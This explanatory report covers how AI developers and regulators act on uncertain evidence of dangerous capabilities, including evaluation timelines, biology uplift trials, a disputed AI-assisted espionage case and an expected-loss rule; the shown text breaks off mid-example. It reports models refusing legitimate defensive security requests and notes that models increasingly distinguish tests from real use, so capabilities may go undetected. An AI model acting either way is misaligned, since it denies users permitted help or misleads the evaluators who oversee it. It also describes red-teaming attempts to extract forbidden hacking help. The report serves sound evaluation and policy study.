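# Acting on Uncertain Evidence of Dangerous AI Capabilities

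## Why decisions come before scientific agreement

Companies that build general-purpose AI models test each new one before release to learn how useful it is and whether it could help someone do serious damage. The same skill is often both useful and dangerous. A model that can find a security flaw in a web browser can help the browser's makers fix it or help a criminal exploit it. The tests rarely establish how dangerous a model is. Specialists interpret the same results differently, and people outside the company often cannot see them. Someone at the company or at a regulator still has to decide whether to release the model, restrict it or keep testing, and the planned release may be only weeks away.

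On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the highest level of hacking ability in the company's own rules. It said it was pausing some work on the model, with testing by government agencies and outside safety organisations still to come.

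### The basic terms

A *dangerous capability* is something a model can do that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Whether a model can do something depends on the circumstances. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, defines capabilities in its glossary as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". A model that fails at a task in a chat window with no tools may succeed when given a computer, a search tool and several hours.

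A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous capability, fixed in advance, at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' policies and found thresholds in nine of them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes an example from the policy of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The threshold is the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This describes a real-world effect, but tests produce scores, so somebody has to judge what score amounts to significant help.

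An *evaluation* is a systematic test of what a model can do or how it behaves. In one evaluation from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company gave the Astra model 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and measured how often the model could turn a flaw into an attack that ran code of the attacker's choice.

A *safeguard* is a measure that lowers the chance of harm from a capable model. The most familiar one is training the model to refuse harmful requests. When OpenAI tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden hacking help, the model refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusal training doesn't remove the capability, so the 8.5% of requests that Astra didn't refuse could still lead to harm.

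### From an internal result to accepted science

A claim that a model has a dangerous capability begins as an internal result, usually some scores and the opinions of the staff who ran the tests. Producing this result takes days. The company's own researchers then repeat and vary the work, mainly to check whether something other than the capability produced the scores. For instance, Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of tasks that involve building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material during training, so it built a test with 20 newer flaws. Experts also directed Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws. On 1 September, 25 days after its first notice, OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold.

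An outside evaluator can catch errors that a company's staff share, but needs time to do it. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the testing periods that companies and evaluators have disclosed, taken mostly from system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with a model. An AI model did much of the compiling, and miclchen checked only part of it by hand. Many companies disclose no testing period, so the figures show a range and not an average.

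| Model | Release | Outside evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days of access |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of work |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks of work |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute (a government body) | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
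| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio (a biosecurity organisation) | 8 days |

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, in *AI Act Documents*, gives 20 business days or more as the appropriate evaluation time for most risks and methods, including designing, debugging and running the tests and analysing the results. None of the periods in the table is that long. GPT-5 comes closest, since METR had access four weeks before release, but its evaluation took only three of those weeks.

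Evaluators who have too little time may not reach any finding. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before the launch. According to the system card, as quoted by miclchen, Apollo expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop, and it declined to give a formal assessment.

Companies usually publish on release day, and what they publish then is not always final. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared with the model on 3 September. Six days later the company added a caution that observing no failures in its alignment tests, which check whether a model keeps to its instructions and limits, did not establish that the model was reliable across settings. On 22 September it corrected some results on medical questions because it had set up the test wrongly. Neither change affected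 the hacking result, but both came after customers had the model. Outside reports can come even later. GPT-4o launched on 13 May 2024, and METR's report on it is dated 7 August, twelve weeks later, in the list of evaluations in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

Independent replication means that researchers with no tie to the developer get the same result themselves. It is easiest with models whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download. In 2025, METR evaluated several models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen with no company involvement.

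Results from a closed model are difficult as well as slow for outsiders to check. The published results for Astra on the 20 V8 flaws came from a version with special access for defensive security work, not from the ordinary product. A researcher who got worse results on the same tasks through a standard account could not easily tell whether OpenAI had overstated the capability or the safeguards were working. Outsiders also cannot build a similar model to check, because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. They add that companies hold internal systems more capable than anything the public can use.

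General acceptance, the last stage, has no specific date. The International AI Safety Report is probably the closest thing the field has to a statement of what is generally accepted, and its first two editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. During 2025, several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons. In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues still found it hard to assess how far practical obstacles, such as getting hold of materials, would stop people who had a model's help.

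*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) says that the field lacks stable scientific consensus because the technology changes so quickly. For example, METR published its report on GPT-5 in August 2025 and its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model, 15 weeks after that. A developer would be selling a newer model by the time specialists could agree about the previous one.

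So a company usually decides whether to release a model around the time of the outside evaluator's report, if there is one. It could in principle hold a worrying model back until other laboratories had confirmed or refuted the finding, but that would take months at least, and for a closed model the company would have to give those laboratories access they now lack. The company would also still have to decide how heavily to guard the model in the meantime, since thieves could try to copy it from the company's computers and staff might want to use it.

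### Capability, likelihood of harm, and what to do

People arguing about a new model often treat three questions as one: what the model can do, how likely harm is if the developer releases it, and what anyone should do about it.

Tests mainly measure what a model can do, but the likelihood of harm also depends on other factors. The Code of Practice separately lists sources of risk outside a model's capabilities, including how the developer releases it, how many people use it, how easily someone could steal it, and how many malicious people might want to misuse it and how capable they are. Two equally capable models can therefore carry very different risks. One developer might offer its model to vetted customers through a monitored service, while another posts the weights online, where anyone can remove the model's refusals.

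Deciding what to do is another kind of question, because the answer depends on how much risk is acceptable and in exchange for what. Ziosi and colleagues follow international risk management standards in treating the analysis of likelihood and consequences and the decision whether to accept the risk as separate stages. An organisation makes that decision against criteria it has set beforehand.

Suppose two members of a company's release committee accept the same test result, that the model can find unknown flaws in popular browsers and write working attacks. They also agree on the rough odds that criminals will get past the model's refusals. One favours a general release because thousands of small software firms could then find and fix holes in their own products, and because a rival will probably sell the same ability within months. The other would give the model only to browser makers and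 a few security teams until they have repaired the worst flaws. More testing would not resolve their disagreement, because it is about who should carry the risk and how much delay is acceptable.

People can also agree on a decision while disagreeing about the science. In 2025, developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices. A biologist who thought the models harmless and one who thought them dangerous could both have accepted that decision without resolving their disagreement about the capability, because the safeguards offered some protection and were only a little inconvenient.

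Keeping the questions apart also makes it easier to see what someone objects to. A person who thinks a restriction is too burdensome may be tempted to argue that the capability is not there, even though their objection is to the burden. Someone who distrusts the company may instead read every ambiguous score as proof of danger.

### Two kinds of error and the evidence dilemma

Anyone who decides before the evidence is conclusive can make two kinds of mistake. A *false alarm* is treating a model as dangerous when it lacks the capability, and a *missed danger* is treating a model as safe when it has the capability. A false alarm needlessly deprives people of useful work. For example, OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate tasks, including defensive security work. If Astra had turned out to be weak, those interruptions would have served no purpose. A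 missed danger makes a harmful tool available to people who will use it, and if the developer has published the weights, it cannot take them back.

A company with uncertain evidence about a model's capabilities can make two errors: treating a safe model as dangerous, or treating a dangerous one as safe. No option rules out both, so the company has to weigh how likely each error is and how bad its consequences would be. Further testing doesn't avoid this choice, because during the tests the company treats the model as dangerous if it withholds it and as safe if it leaves it on sale.

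Both errors can also be hard to recognise afterwards. If a company restricts a model and nothing bad happens, the restrictions may have worked or the model may not have been dangerous. A missed danger may stay hidden until somebody exploits it.

Governments face a wider version of the problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and difficult to assess. Policymakers who act early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues attribute the dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding and to developers knowing things about their models that governments do not. Competition makes it worse, since a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not.

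A government can act too early even when the danger is real, if it writes a rule that misses the danger. Some existing rules, for example, apply to models whose training used more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can improve a model by giving it more computing power while it works on an answer, and Bengio and colleagues note that this may make such rules less effective.

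Bengio and colleagues do not try to resolve the dilemma. They call their report "not prescriptive", and it makes no specific policy recommendations. The advisory panel, with members nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, endorses no particular regulatory approach. The report summarises what researchers know, lists the gaps, and describes what developers and governments already do. One practice it describes is the "if-then commitment", a developer's promise to apply particular safeguards if a model reaches a given threshold. Bengio and colleagues caution that there is little evidence so far on how well any of these practices work in the real world. Anyone who cites the report as a case for strict rules now, or for waiting, is adding their own judgement about which error is worse.

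## Why experts disagree about what capability tests show

Nobody can directly test whether a model would help a terrorist make a biological weapon, because the test would require someone to make one. Researchers rely instead on indirect evidence, mainly from question benchmarks, attempts by experts to misuse a model, controlled trials with volunteers, and real-world incidents. Experts can accept all the measurements and still disagree about the danger, because inferring the danger from them requires assumptions that the data do not test.

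### Question benchmarks

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, so researchers can score different models in the same way. The Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, covers practical problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to a METR post (2026) by a researcher who helped run a large biology trial.

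Anyone who infers danger from a model's benchmark score has to assume that an attacker could get equally good answers from the model. But experts write benchmark questions in technical language, and a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices several leading models to use on benchmark questions. On a molecular biology test, models working alone scored 49%, while novices using models scored 25%.

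One also has to assume that the attacker's main obstacle was a lack of knowledge. If the obstacle is manual skill or getting materials, a model that answers every question correctly might make little difference.

A high score may not even reflect knowledge, because the model may have seen the questions in training. This is called *contamination*, and OpenAI feared it with Astra. Some participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues found the full text of questions from two public benchmarks on the internet, where developers also gather training data.

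A benchmark is *saturated* when models score so high that it no longer separates one from another. METR explains that companies used to rely on models doing worse than biology experts to help rule out risks. This was reasonable because a model that knew less than a virologist was unlikely to be much help with a virus. Models now beat experts on most of these benchmarks, so the scores no longer offer that reassurance, but a high score does not establish that a model is dangerous.

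Developers respond with harder and more realistic benchmarks. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because benchmarks built on images from scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday lab work. These tasks are closer to real work, but the model still only has to interpret an experiment that someone else carried out.

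### Expert red-teaming

In *red-teaming*, experts pose as attackers and try to get dangerous help from a model. They produce transcripts or plans and judge how useful these would be to a real attacker. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study led from Amazon, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues value red-teaming as a way to prove that a dangerous capability exists, but argue that it cannot show by itself whether a model makes non-experts better at planning an attack than they would be with public tools.

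An expert who extracts a correct recipe from a model knew what to ask for and could recognise a correct answer, but a novice might be unable to do either. The recipe may also be easy to find without a model. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reviewed the worrying answers that models gave its red teams and found that most of the content was already on the internet.

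A failed attempt is harder to interpret, since the model may lack the capability or the experts may have gone about it badly.

### Why a capability is easier to show than to exclude

One working attack proves that a model can produce one in those conditions, but failures never prove that it can't, because someone else might succeed with better instructions, better tools or more time.

Suppose testers make 60 independent attempts to get a piece of dangerous help from a model, each with the same chance of success, and all of them fail. The 95% upper limit on that chance is then about three divided by the number of attempts, or 5%. An attacker who could make 1,000 such attempts might still succeed up to 50 times. Real attackers won't make the same attempts as the testers, so the true limit could be higher.

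*Elicitation* is the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance. When elicitation is weak, the test measures the testers' skill as much as the model's. Bengio and colleagues write that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

For these reasons, companies often announce that they cannot rule a capability out. Readers will overestimate the danger if they take this to mean that the model has the capability, which is a much stronger claim, and underestimate it if they think the company found nothing.

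### The first uplift trials

*Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. An uplift trial measures it by randomly assigning people to work with or without the model. Such a trial addresses two weaknesses of red-teaming because it can use novices as participants and has a comparison group. To infer danger from the results, one must still assume that the volunteers resemble attackers, that the task resembles making a weapon, and that the trial is large enough to detect an effect that matters.

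Two studies from early 2024, both of models that are now obsolete, set the pattern. In the one Mouton and colleagues ran at RAND, an American research institute, twelve teams of three played malicious groups planning a biological attack. They had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two language models. Three extra teams with different backgrounds used the models too.

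Eight specialists scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility and for operational feasibility. Because an attack needs both the biology and the operations to work, Mouton and colleagues multiplied the two scores and took the square root. A plan that scored 9 for biology and 1 for operations got 3 overall, instead of the 5 an ordinary average would have given it.

Plans made with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than plans made without one, according to AI CERTs, a certification company. The P value was 0.64, far above the conventional 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance. If the models had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up 64% of the time. Assuming an ordinary two-sided test, these figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly one point either side of the estimate. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was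 beyond the models of summer 2023. They also acknowledged that differences between the teams probably mattered much more than access to a model, which would make a modest effect very hard to see in 15 plans. The highest score went to an extra team whose members knew a lot about language models but had no background in biology or operations. That suggests elicitation mattered, though it was only one team.

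OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students with at least one university course in biology on five research questions about making a biological threat. A random half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, while the rest could use only the internet. On a ten-point accuracy scale, the average score was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 for the biologists and 0.25 points higher for the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI warned that a study of this size could detect only very large effects.

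Neither study found a significant difference, but the researchers drew different conclusions. Mouton and colleagues wrote that the models did not substantially increase the risk, while OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 might help experts find dangerous information. This may be partly because OpenAI's biologists used a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous requests.

### The laboratory trial of 2025

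Written plans leave out the physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 people with little laboratory experience into a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). An earlier, smaller pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), had untrained staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory put DNA into bacteria.

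Active Site, a research organisation, ran the trial. It assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and another 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone worked without human guidance on tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

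Four people with AI (5.2% of the group) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a *risk ratio* of 0.79, so the AI group did slightly worse. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

If 6.6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, the interval for these ratios corresponds to between 1.6% and 17% succeeding with AI. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

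A reader who feared a huge effect can reasonably take this as good news, because a fivefold increase is well outside the interval. Specialists and experienced forecasters who had not seen the results predicted that 27% of the AI group would succeed, but 5.2% did. The 95% interval for that figure goes no higher than about 13%. METR reports that the result surprised most of the experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

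The trial can't settle whether AI doubles a novice's chances, because two is inside the interval. Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes than they got. They calculate that with so few, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Given five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed about 13 for the difference to be statistically significant. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on how models refuse biological requests, attributes much of the uncertainty to the high failure rate in both groups.

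The forecasts show how these readings differ. The forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed, a ratio of 2.25. The trial refuted the success rate they predicted for the AI group, but not the ratio they predicted between the groups.

Other measurements in the same trial lean towards some uplift. In the AI group, 68.8% of people managed to grow cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group (P = 0.059). The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the overall pattern as a positive trend. That is fair, but Hong and colleagues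 chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a test fixed in advance.

The trial was too small to rule out a modest uplift, but it is evidence against a large one. Which of these matters more depends on how much uplift one thinks is dangerous. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, they would associate it with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The 2025 result makes a fivefold uplift from the models of that time very unlikely. The forecasters' estimates of biological risk also moved closer together after they saw the result and each other's forecasts, so even an inconclusive trial can reduce disagreement.

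### Why the novices failed

Even people who accept that the models of 2025 helped very little have to decide why before they can predict how much newer ones will help. One explanation is that the work depends on *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people learn by doing laboratory work and find hard to put into words. A better chatbot might not help much with that. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. The other possibility is that the models gave bad advice, a problem that better models could fix.

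In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), working with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, examined participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on a DNA assembly task that began with choosing the right pieces from a list. They found that only 29 people in the AI group had used both the right pieces and a method that could work. The original analysis had counted 56 as choosing correctly, but many of them had asked for right and wrong pieces together and then used the wrong ones. Because only 12 of the 56 finished the task, manual skill had looked like the main obstacle.

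If 12 of 29 people succeeded at the physical part, the success rate there was as high as 41%, compared with 21% when all 56 are counted. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the other 27 would have failed anyway. The 29 may also have been more careful people from the start. Still, choosing the pieces is a computer problem that needs no manual skill, and the researchers found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the errors. This is a good reason not to apply the 2025 result to current models.

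How participants used AI may also have contributed to the result. They had four hours of training in it. Their total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), and 40% never uploaded a picture. But participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so encouraging heavier use might not have changed the result.

### Why computer-based trials give different answers

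Zhang and colleagues also tested novices with models from 2025 and found a large effect. Their 57 participants worked on eight sets of biology problems at a computer, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes this result as 4.16 times "more accurate", but the figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly 3.5 times as high.

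The whole interval is above one, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the results on six of the eight problem sets came from ten people, who each alternated between working with and without AI. It is uncertain how well they represent novices in general. Some participants also had experience in testing AI models, which could make them better at using one than a typical novice. On a virology design problem, where everyone received the key scientific paper, the AI group scored 53% and the internet group 58%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that handing out the paper removed the need to search the literature, a task models are good at.

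The two trials do not contradict each other, since models can help a great deal with questions and much less with laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that models may be lowering the barrier of tacit knowledge, but their tasks were all digital, so the laboratory trial is better evidence on that point.

Gupta and colleagues ran a much larger trial, in which 527 people with limited scientific training wrote plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some used an unreleased model from the start, some never used it, and some wrote a plan without it and then used it to revise the plan. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. The researchers counted an improvement as "material" only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for people who started with the model and for people who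 used it to revise.

Only radiological weapons met that standard. For biological weapons, the experts rated the model's teaching as good as a specialist's in 19% of cases, but the people who used the model did not write materially better plans. A red team that saw only the model's answers could have reported an alarming capability. But because the standard is demanding, "no material uplift" can include a real but smaller effect. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts' estimates of success remain guesses. Gupta and colleagues regard this limitation as unavoidable.

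Researchers also still run very small trials. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes one with 20 novices. Ten used Beam, a new model, to plan the reconstruction of a virus, and ten used Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and the developer used the study as part of its judgment of how much risk Beam's release would add. With groups this small, even a large difference may not be statistically significant. If two out of ten people succeeded in one group and six out of ten in the other, the usual test would give a P value of 0.17. The trial also answers a narrower question than the others do, because it measures only the difference between the two models, which could be zero even if both helped novices a great deal.

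Most of these trials involve novices, so they provide little evidence about people who already have training. METR notes that trials with teams of experts would be harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

### Incidents and the espionage dispute

Evidence from incidents avoids the problem of stand-in tasks because it comes from actual attacks. But outsiders have to assume that investigators correctly identified the attackers and how much the model contributed. Incidents are also a poor guide to how common misuse is, since they include only the attackers somebody noticed.

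One of the most disputed cases comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). On 13 November, the company announced that it had detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to spy on organisations including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic claimed that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work and called the operation a fundamental shift in how hackers use AI.

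Security researchers objected almost at once, for different reasons. Some called the report "made up", according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), while others thought Anthropic had exaggerated a real event. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) covered doubts about how independently the AI had worked. Such a percentage depends heavily on what one counts, since an AI might run 90% of the commands while people make all the important decisions.

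In PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*, a critic asked why the attackers got what they wanted from the model 90% of the time when ordinary users get flattery, refusals and nonsense. It was reasonable to ask for evidence, but the question is a weak argument that Anthropic's report was false, because a state-backed group could put far more work into getting useful output from the model than an ordinary user would.

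The Stack reported a more serious complaint, that Anthropic described at length how its AI could help intruders but gave defenders too little usable information. Security companies often publish technical traces of an attack, such as the internet addresses it came from, so that others can search their own records for the same intruder. Those traces would also have let outsiders check Anthropic's account. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told CyberScoop that he could not disclose all the evidence pointing to China. The Stack also quoted the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate freely available models out of existence. His accusation is about motive, and it could be true even if the campaign happened exactly as Anthropic described.

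Other evidence makes the account more plausible. CyberScoop noted that researchers at New York University had built a similar system earlier in 2025, using a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported growing evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks, though they attributed that evidence to security analyses by AI companies. Anthropic published another misuse report in September 2026, which Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software, tags with more than 30 of the company's labels for attackers. By then OpenAI's Astra had also found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser. This evidence supports the view that AI can do much of a hacker's work, but it does not establish how much Claude did in September 2025. The best evidence on that is in Anthropic's own logs.

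### Why peer review may not settle the matter

In ordinary peer review, a few specialists judge a paper's methods and reasoning before a journal publishes it. If the paper describes the work fully, other scientists can repeat it. Claims about dangerous capabilities often come without a full description of the work behind them.

Some of the evidence is secret, as in the espionage case, or comes from versions of a model that outsiders cannot use. A reviewer could confirm that the statistics were right but not that the model behaved as the company reported.

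OpenAI withheld other details in 2024, including its full task list and marking scheme, because they could help someone make a weapon. It treated a score of 8 out of 10 as a threshold for increased concern, but readers need the marking scheme to judge whether that threshold is right. A journal could show the material to reviewers in confidence, and everyone else would have to trust them. Hong and colleagues could publish much more because their stand-in virus was harmless, but they still had an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assess the risks of publication.

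Models also change faster than researchers can study them. Hong and colleagues' trial cost $1.9 million and took four people working full-time for more than a year, according to METR. Four new leading models came out during the trial, and participants started using two of them partway through. The trial ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year, each covering several models, and using the results to check what scores on quicker benchmarks mean for real people. That would shorten the delay but not remove it. Rodriguez and colleagues published their explanation of the novices' failures in November 2026, more than 14 months after the trial ended.

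## Weighing a false alarm against a missed danger

A company that doesn't know whether its model has a dangerous capability can use simple arithmetic to weigh a false alarm against a missed danger. Doctors face a similar choice when a patient may have a disease and the treatment has side effects, and medical researchers have worked out the mathematics in detail.

### The expected-loss rule

The *expected loss* of a decision is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of losing $50 million, for example, is an expected loss of $5 million.

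Suppose a company must choose between an ordinary release and a restricted one. Real restrictions vary in strength and experts may not agree on any probability, but the rule is easiest to derive with one restriction and one agreed figure. Four quantities matter:

- *p* is the probability that the model has the capability.
- *H* is the expected harm of an ordinary release if it does.
- *r* is the share of that harm that the restriction would prevent.
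- *C* is the cost of the restriction.

If the model lacks the capability, an ordinary release does none of this harm, so its expected loss is *p* × *H*. The company loses *C* by restricting the release, whether or not the model has the capability. If the model does have it, the restriction still leaves a share 1 − *r* of the harm. The expected loss of restricting is therefore *C* + *p* × (1 − *r*) × *H*.

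Restricting is better when its expected loss is the lower of the two:

C + p(1 − r)H < pH

Subtracting p(1 − r)H from both sides leaves C < prH. Dividing by rH gives the rule:

restrict when p > C / (rH)

This cut-off probability is the loss the restriction causes divided by the harm it would prevent if the capability were present. An effective restriction that causes little loss has a low cut-off, so it can be worthwhile even when the capability is unlikely. If the loss is greater than the harm the restriction could prevent, the cut-off is above 100% and the company should never adopt it.

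*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives a medical formula of the same form. It divides the harm of a treatment by the product of the untreated disease's harm and the proportion of that harm the treatment prevents. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI models, using the ratio between the harms of the two errors. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, the developer should release only when the odds that the model is unsafe are 1 to 100 or lower.

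Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same factor in both the probability and the consequences. Here *p* refers only to the capability, and *H* already allows for the chance that nobody tries to misuse it. If a committee lowered *p* because few people want to start an epidemic, and then used the same *H*, it would count the rarity of attackers twice and underestimate the danger.

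One objection to the rule is that it treats a 1% chance of losing $10 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $100 million. Many people would give a catastrophe extra weight, especially one from which society might not recover. They can still use the rule by putting a higher value on *H*, which lowers the cut-off.

### What the cost of a restriction includes

The largest part of *C* is often the benefit users lose. Some people cannot use the restricted model at all, and others get it late or find that it refuses legitimate work. A delay of a few weeks can matter a lot when models go out of date within months.

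In computer security, some of those users are defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused or gave evasive answers to 12.2% of them. The rate was 34.3% for requests to analyse malicious software and 43.8% for requests to make a system more secure. The models refused more often when students said they had permission, possibly because attackers often make the same claim.

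Those rates don't apply to current models, and they don't measure how much harm refusals do, since a student can reword a request or find the answer elsewhere. But requests for help with defence still resemble requests for help with attack, and Campbell and colleagues note that an automated defensive system may be unable to rephrase a refused request. They also note that attackers can use tools that don't refuse, which lowers *r* as well.

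A better-designed restriction can have a lower *C*. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging each request by its technical content, including how much it would help an attacker, how much it would help a defender and how often legitimate users make such requests. If this let more defenders through without helping more attackers, the cut-off would fall, and the company could justify the restriction at a lower probability of danger.

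Some users will respond to a restriction by moving to a rival with weaker safeguards. Any extra risk that ordinary customers face by switching belongs in *C*. If would-be attackers switch, the restriction prevents less harm, so *r* is lower. Counting the attackers' move in both *C* and *r* would make restrictions look worse than they are.

The answer also depends on whose losses count. If a customer switches to an equally good and safe product, the company loses a sale but the public loses very little. A regulator would leave most of that loss out of *C*, while the company's finance department would include all of it.

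### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model can find and exploit serious software flaws. If it can, an ordinary release would cause $2 billion of expected harm. The company could instead offer the model only to vetted customers, which would prevent 90% of that harm and cost $100 million.

The cut-off is 100 / (0.9 × 2,000), or 5.6%. Since 10% is above that, the company should restrict the model. The expected losses confirm it:

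- An ordinary release has an expected loss of 10% of 2,000, which is 200.
- A restriction costs 100, plus 10% of the 200 of harm that it would fail to prevent, which makes 120.

Restricting is right even though the capability is probably absent. Nine times out of ten, the alarm will be false and the company will have spent 100 without preventing any harm. The decision will still have been sound, just as insuring a house is sound even if it never burns down.

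The example assumes that restriction causes the same loss whether or not the model is dangerous. In computer security, the loss may be greater when the capability is real, because defenders give up a more useful tool. If the loss from restriction were 300 with the capability and 100 without it, the cut-off would rise to 6.25%, and restriction would still be right.

Leaving out harm to other people changes the cut-off much more. If the company would bear only a tenth of the harm but the whole cost of the restriction, its private cut-off would be 56%. It would then release the model, although restricting it would be better for society as a whole.

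### What a further test is worth

The company may be able to run another test before deciding. Suppose the test has a *sensitivity* of 80%, meaning that a model with the capability has an 80% chance of testing positive. It also has a *specificity* of 90%, meaning that a model without the capability has a 90% chance of testing negative.

At a probability of 10%, 100 out of 1,000 models like this one have the capability. The test detects 80 of them and misses 20. Of the 900 models without the capability, 90 get a false positive and 810 get a correct negative.

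Of the 830 models that test negative, 20 are dangerous, or 2.4%. That is below the cut-off, so the company should release a model that tests negative. Of the 170 that test positive, 80 are dangerous, or 47%, so the company should restrict any model that tests positive.

The expected loss with the test has three parts:

- There is a 2% chance that the test misses the capability and the company releases a dangerous model, which adds 40.
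- There is a 17% chance of a positive result and a restriction, which adds 17.
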